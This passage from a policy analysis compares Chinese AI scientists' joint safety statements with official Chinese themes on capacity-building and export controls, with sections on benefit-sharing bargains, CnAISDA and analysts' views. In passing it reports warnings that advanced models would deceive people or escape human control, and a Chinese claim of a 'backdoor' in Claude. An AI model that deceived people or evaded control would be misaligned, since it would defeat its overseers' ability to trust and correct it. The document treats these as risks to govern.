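*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) later separated three things that members could share: inputs such as computing power, access to AI systems, and a share of the money AI earns. The money could help a government without enabling it to build AI itself. Computing power comes closest to the "foundational capabilities" that the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun called a right in October 2026.

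The bargain would be excellent for a poor country. Its health ministry would get computing time for a medical model in return for a promise not to train the world's most powerful AI, which the country could not build. Countries such as India or the United Arab Emirates, which have the money or the engineers to build large systems, would be giving up more and would expect a large reward for accepting limits.

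An agreement would be hardest to reach between the United States and China. China most wants advanced chips, and Washington withholds them partly to preserve its lead, so the obvious trade is chips for verified limits. There are hints that Beijing already links the two subjects. After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open talks on AI safety, *People's Daily* published a commentary that Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) read as attaching conditions. But linking them is risky because safety cooperation could then collapse with every quarrel over trade, which is a good reason to keep it separate from geopolitical competition, as the Venice signatories wanted.

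China could test a smaller bargain through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which could offer more computing power to members that test their models and report serious incidents. None of the organization's three announced priorities includes such a condition, and China has long advertised its aid as free of political conditions. A technical condition would be easier to defend than a political one, especially if China paid for the testing.

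### Misuse and broken promises

The first objection to these bargains is that recipients can misuse what they receive. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea had, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003 while building a bomb. AI is harder to control in one respect, because a thief can copy model weights in hours, while a country must make or steal every kilogram of plutonium.

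Recipients, by contrast, worry that suppliers will not deliver. After India's test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. Developing countries complained that the group was withholding technology the treaty had promised them. In 2008 the group gave India an exemption, which provided many of the treaty's benefits even though India had never signed it.

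Countries that supply AI can cut off access quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, according to RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Weeks later, Chinese officials were discussing their own export limits.

The remedies for these two problems conflict, because a supplier that can switch off a service to stop misuse can also break its promise by switching it off.

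| Form of access | Can the supplier stop misuse? | Can the recipient rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training for engineers and regulators | Hardly, but the direct danger is small | Yes, if the people stay |
| Published weights below a danger threshold | No | Yes |
| Chips installed in the recipient's country | Partly, by withholding repairs and replacements | Mostly, until they wear out |
| A powerful model on the supplier's servers | Yes, by closing accounts | No |

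A sensible agreement would mix these forms. Suppliers would give members training and the weights of less dangerous models outright, but keep the strongest models on servers. They could promise not to cut off a member's access to those servers unless an independent panel found a serious breach, though they could suspend it briefly in an emergency. Members could also put some of the servers in several countries under joint management, so that neither Washington nor Beijing could end the service alone. Both governments would have to give up some of the leverage their AI industries now give them, and neither has offered to do so.

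## Why do the two sets of texts differ?

The setting explains much of the difference on capacity-building. Several Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statements support capacity-building when they speak to Chinese media, write for Chinese institutions or address American politicians, but the joint statements cover it only briefly. The setting explains less about why the joint statements omit export controls. Among the best-known signatories, a retired diplomat criticizes American efforts to hold back Chinese technology, while the computer scientists mostly talk about danger in every setting. Western signatories also leave out their own governments' main themes, so part of the cause is not specific to China.

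### What each explanation predicts

If Chinese scientists and officials divide the work, the scientists would accept the development themes when somebody raised them but leave the campaigning to diplomats, and the diplomats would leave technical danger to the scientists. If the difference comes from the audience, the same scientist would discuss the AI divide in the *People's Daily* but not mention it in a room full of people from Western laboratories. If the scientists have different priorities from the officials, the scientists would concentrate on catastrophe in every setting and choose safety whenever it conflicted with development.

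The prediction about diplomats is wrong. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI must stay under human control at all times, and in the same speech asked that every country benefit from it. Any division of labour is therefore only partial, because officials cover both safety and shared benefits, while the scientists' joint statements mainly cover safety.

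Silence is hard to interpret, because a scientist who never mentions export controls may be leaving them to diplomats or may not care about them. Cases where scientists had to choose between safety and an official theme are more informative. In 2024, for example, the IDAIS signatories proposed restricting market access for the sake of safety, although free trade in technology is a Chinese official theme.

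### Five signatories outside the joint statements

Xue Lan has spoken in an unusually wide range of settings. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), advises China's State Council and signed two of the first three IDAIS statements, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

At the end of April 2026, less than two weeks after the London dialogue, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public panel on Capitol Hill about the existential risks of AI. Xue and Zeng Yi took part alongside Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. According to the transcript in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Sanders reminded Xue that he had once called geopolitical rivalry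 "the big elephant in the room" and asked him to discuss it.

Xue rejected the idea of an AI race between the United States and China, because a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries in the lead. He proposed joint work on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. He also wanted the two countries to promote capacity-building and narrow the AI divide, and called it "frightening" to imagine a few countries and companies holding the most powerful tools while everyone else had nothing.

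Xue did not complain about export controls, although Sanders had given him an ideal opening to do so. But he brought up capacity-building unprompted, before an American audience that had come to hear about existential risk. This counts against the simplest form of the audience explanation, since speaking to a Western audience did not stop him from raising the subject.

His institute's news report, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), makes his proposals sound slightly more official. According to the report, he suggested mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, but neither appears in the transcript of his remarks in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

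Three months later Xue gave an interview to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper (translated by Pekingnology, 2026). He praised Xi's "vision and foresight", argued that WAICO complements the UN, and expected Chinese companies to profit from building AI systems in the Global South. But he also called loss of control the most concerning kind of risk, and said a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked whether other countries had matched China's initiatives, he declined to "comment further on the United States".

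Xue told a Tsinghua conference on the digital economy that a competition was coming among "sociotechnical systems", meaning technology together with the institutions, infrastructure and culture around it. In the lecture, published in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (Xue, 2026), he presented such a system as a basis for China's move from follower to "shaper of global technological development". He had rejected the language of a race when speaking in Washington, and at Tsinghua he credited the idea of competing systems to other scholars.

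Xue wanted people to keep control of AI in all three settings, and he did not criticize export controls in any of them. His language about China's role was much more official at home.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three joint IDAIS statements, but her own writing differs more from them. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) cited China's UN resolution on capacity-building and accused the United States of "consistent" efforts to block Chinese technology, which she said were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". She called geopolitical interference a third level of concern about AI safety, after the risks of current applications and those of future systems.

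Fu also disagreed with her fellow signatory Yoshua Bengio about open-source AI. On a panel in Paris, Bengio worried that malicious users would exploit it. Fu accepted that it carries risks but argued that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses sooner, and said she was more worried about the opaque models of some large companies.

Fu wrote her article in English for the *South China Morning Post*, but the Chinese account of her Paris remarks, Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理*, contains much the same points about geopolitics and open source. Language and readership therefore seem to matter little in her case. The texts she signs with foreign scientists leave out her complaints. Her career in diplomacy may also have made her more willing than the others to criticize Washington, as one would expect under a division of labour.

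Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke only about risk at the Sanders panel. He said nobody has scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe enough. He also doubted that a perfectly safe AI is mathematically possible, and mentioned 94 classes of safety threat that his Beijing institute had identified. MIRI notes that in 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

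Zeng did, however, co-lead the World Internet Conference report that criticized export controls, and he sat on the UN advisory body that recommended a global AI fund. Both projects had wide mandates and many contributors, so they are weaker evidence of his own priorities than his speeches are.

Andrew Yao spoke about catastrophe even at WAIC, the conference where China announces its development policies. In July 2024, he said there that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A year later he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Both warnings fit the explanation that the two sets of texts reflect different priorities. But Singer and colleagues and MIRI collected these quotations to document concern about AI risk, so they had little reason to include anything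 Yao may have said about developing countries.

The evidence on Ya-Qin Zhang is even weaker. In a news item for Chinese readers, Tsinghua AIR, the institute he founded, presented the London dialogue as a warning about cyberattacks and biological misuse. This shows that writing for Chinese readers is not enough by itself to make a text include the development themes, but the institute's staff wrote the item, so it is little evidence of Zhang's own opinions.

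| Signatory | Background | Capacity-building or the AI divide outside IDAIS | American restrictions outside IDAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Diplomacy | Cites the UN resolution | Criticizes them directly |
| Xue Lan | Public policy | Raises the AI divide in Washington; supports WAICO in Chinese media | Speaks of rivalry, without criticizing export controls |
| Zeng Yi | AI research and ethics | In reports with many contributors | In one such report |
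| Andrew Yao | Computer science | Absent from his best-known warnings | Absent from his best-known warnings |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Computer science and industry | Little evidence | Little evidence |

Willingness to criticize Washington seems to depend more on a person's profession than on the audience, although five people are a small sample. Other Chinese scholars fit the pattern. Li Yan, who studies technology at a leading state think tank on national security, compared American policy towards China with the earlier containment of the Soviet Union and Japan. *AI Safety in China* reports that Li also warned in the same interview that people could lose control of self-learning AI. The Chinese news site Guancha interviewed Cai Cuihong, who studies international relations at Fudan University, about American pressure and published the interview as *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward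 China* (2026). Specialists in foreign policy would naturally handle such questions even if no official had assigned them to do so.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, at an event alongside an AI summit in Paris. Fu described it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study the risks of advanced AI in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad, and in June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own.

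The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name has them in the opposite order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to emphasize safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home, as the audience explanation predicts.

The initiative that CnAISDA presented in Paris shows much less of this adjustment. Both the Chinese and English versions call for early warnings about AI that could threaten human existence, and for the UN to be the central platform for discussing governance. The last of the six proposals asks leading AI countries to help others build capacity through infrastructure, testing platforms and policy exchanges. The Chinese version names developing countries as the recipients and limits the aim to better safety governance, while the English version uses the vaguer "AI-developing nations" and refers to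 AI governance in general.

The initiative does not claim an equal right to develop AI or object to export controls. No American scientist had to sign it, so a foreign veto cannot explain these omissions. But its authors wanted to work with foreign safety institutes, and attacking American policy would have been a bad way to start.

China now has WAICO for capacity-building and CnAISDA for talks about safety, but the state does not seem to have designed this apparent division of labour from the start. Singer and colleagues report that in 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete to become China's safety institute, and some set up websites that presented them as the institute. Yao, Xue, Zeng and others had been warning about catastrophic risks before the government backed CnAISDA, and they appear to have sought the safety role because they cared about the subject.

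### One Tsinghua centre, three settings

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu leads, allows a closer comparison because its staff work both with foreign experts and for Chinese ministries. From 2024 to 2025, CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss-based mediation organization, held four meetings with European experts. The organizers' *Summary and Key Outcomes* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026) discusses accidents with military AI, such as a system mistaking a civilian ship for a threat. It recommends sharing information about incidents and slowing down AI-assisted decisions so that people have time to judge.

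The summary mentions neither export controls nor capacity-building for poorer countries. This omission is weak evidence for any of the explanations, because the organizers chose international security as the subject before the first meeting.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, discussed different topics on a podcast in July 2026. In *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), she and two guests spent about nine minutes on why capacity-building in developing countries matters. They also discussed American views of WAICO.

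Five weeks later Xiao published an agenda in *Foreign Policy* for the planned US–China talks on AI. Her essay, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), covers misuse, malfunctions and effects on society such as job losses. She proposed a joint technical working group, emergency contact points and a list of AI-enabled cyberattacks that both sides would renounce. The agenda did not include helping developing countries.

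Xiao did raise American restrictions, but as an obstacle to safety work. She urged both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, a much milder position than the official complaint about containment. She also criticized Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda. The reciprocal measures that worried her included a Chinese warning about a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. In May, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) had similarly described American policy as turning towards strategic competition while arguing that cooperation on safety was still possible.

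Her podcast and essay fit the audience explanation, but they also differ in subject. Anyone discussing WAIC in July 2026 had to discuss WAICO, while a writer on bilateral talks could reasonably leave it out. A better test would compare statements on the same subject to two audiences, and Fu's come closest to meeting that condition.

### Foreign co-signers and limits on Chinese scientists

IDAIS statements require consensus, and some American and European signatories would probably refuse to condemn export controls that their governments defend on security grounds. That could explain why the statements don't mention export controls, but not why they leave out capacity-building. Western scientists accepted a sentence on capacity-building in Oxford, and the United States co-sponsored China's UN resolution. More likely, nobody insisted on keeping the subject once the statements became narrower.

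The CnAISDA initiative, the World Internet Conference report and the scientific societies' initiative of April 2026 were all written under Chinese institutions, so they offer a rough test of whether control of the drafting explains the difference. All three support capacity-building, but only the World Internet Conference report explicitly objects to export controls. When Chinese institutions lead the drafting, then, support for capacity-building reliably returns, but the objection to export controls returns only sometimes. A Cambridge scholar co-led the World Internet Conference report, so foreign involvement does not always prevent such criticism.

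Chinese scientists also face political limits. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities follow national objectives. CISS does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. A professor who publicly defended American chip controls could expect trouble.

But these limits cannot easily explain why the scientists leave out themes that the state promotes, such as the AI divide, because a cautious scientist who wanted to please officials would mention them. The limits might still discourage scientists from discussing relations with the United States at all, and Xue's reluctance to comment on the country is consistent with that. The limits also make the *People's Daily* interview poor evidence of what Xue privately believes about Xi's policies.

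The limits leave considerable room on safety, where Zeng has backed two demands that are not Chinese government policy. He told the Sanders panel that he and Xue had supported a call to stop the development of superintelligence, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause large AI experiments.

Researchers could separate the five causes with evidence that outsiders mostly lack.

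| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Division of labour | Planning documents that assign subjects, or scientists who refer questions about trade to officials |
| Different audiences | One person treating the same subject differently before different listeners |
| Different priorities | Chinese scientists supporting binding limits on AI even without access to more chips in return |
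| Foreign co-signers | Early drafts of IDAIS statements from which foreign participants removed a passage |
| Political limits | Chinese scientists giving different answers in anonymous surveys, or after moving abroad |

Drafts of the IDAIS statements would be the most useful evidence. If Chinese participants proposed language against export controls and foreign participants removed it, the omission would show little about Chinese priorities. If nobody proposed such language, a foreign veto would be a much weaker explanation.

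### Western scientists and their governments

The American government's main themes are growth, technological leadership and alliances. Singer and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance's remark at the 2025 Paris summit that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI in June 2026. They signed it at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, which by then had 24 members.

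Western scientists such as Russell and Bengio did not use the IDAIS statements to praise American leadership, argue for an alliance of democracies or defend chip controls. They left out their governments' favourite subjects, just as Yao and Zhang left out China's. Western scientists do not face Chinese political limits, so those limits cannot be the only reason for such omissions. Signatories leave out of a joint text whatever would divide them, and people who attend a dialogue on catastrophic risk usually want to focus on that subject.

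Outside the joint statements, Western and Chinese researchers respond differently to their governments' AI policies. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Sanders and the panel's scientists broke with both parties' habit of treating AI as a race against China. It also reports that Tegmark joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to Sanders and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon. Western researchers can thus join politicians in openly opposing national policy. Xue and Fu, by contrast, support much of their government's position when they speak for themselves.

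Dissent draws criticism in Washington too. Pekingnology reports that Fox News accused Senator Sanders of "cozying up" to Chinese officials and that a *Washington Post* editorial called his idea of cooperation dangerous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Xiao called in *Foreign Policy* for meetings where researchers from both countries could speak without fearing for their future travel or their employers' reputations.

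Like Xue, Bengio, a Western IDAIS convener, has taken up the AI divide at the UN, where the setting called for it. He co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose first report, presented in July 2026, found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The report attributed the AI divide to differences in countries' capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to the technology. This is close to the Chinese distinction between developing AI and merely using it.

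The UN consultation before the panel's presentation tested priorities more directly, because participants had to rank them. It drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Their summary does not separate Chinese respondents from others, and people who answer a UN consultation are not a random sample. Even so, the consultation is the best evidence that priorities differ, and it suggests that in many countries besides China, the main division is between governments and nearly everyone else.

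### Where analysts disagree

Singer and colleagues believe the people behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but describe them as a minority in a policy community focused on growth. They think the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. On this view, the scientists and the state have different priorities, but both benefit from the arrangement because the scientists gain influence and Beijing gains representatives whom foreign safety institutes take seriously.

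MIRI's memo presents a more unified picture, listing warnings by Xi, Premier Li Qiang, Yao, Zeng and Xue together as signs that China is willing to coordinate on AI. The quotations are relevant, but MIRI chose passages on governance technology and a UN institution from the government's 2023 initiative and left out its attack on exclusive groups. This selection makes the officials' views look closer to the scientists' than they are.

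*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* includes conflicting expert views on how far the scientists' concerns have spread. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin reported that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of following rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Contacts close to the regulators told him that safety mainly meant security and control of information. He therefore expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thought cooperation against cyber and biological misuse was more promising.

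Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo and others that Xi's words "could have been written by me". Triolo saw a maturing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that could work with foreign counterparts. Kristy Loke, the third contributor to discuss Chinese policy, considered openness the main theme of Xi's speech. She read it as rejecting an arms race in which a lead of a few months would be decisive, but noted that his account of the risks overlaps with Western concerns.

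Much of the disagreement between Graylin, Triolo and Loke comes from whom they studied. Graylin relied on laboratories and people close to the regulators, Triolo concentrated on institutions that test AI, and Loke analysed the leadership's strategy. All three can be largely right if concern about losing control of AI is strong among safety researchers, newer among leaders and weak in companies. In that case, the IDAIS signatories would differ from Chinese laboratories as well as from Chinese diplomats.

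Several of the people Graylin and colleagues met also argued that American chip controls make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power cut back on testing. The IDAIS scientists could use this argument to discuss export controls as a safety issue. However, a laboratory with more chips might use them to train a stronger model instead of testing the one it has.
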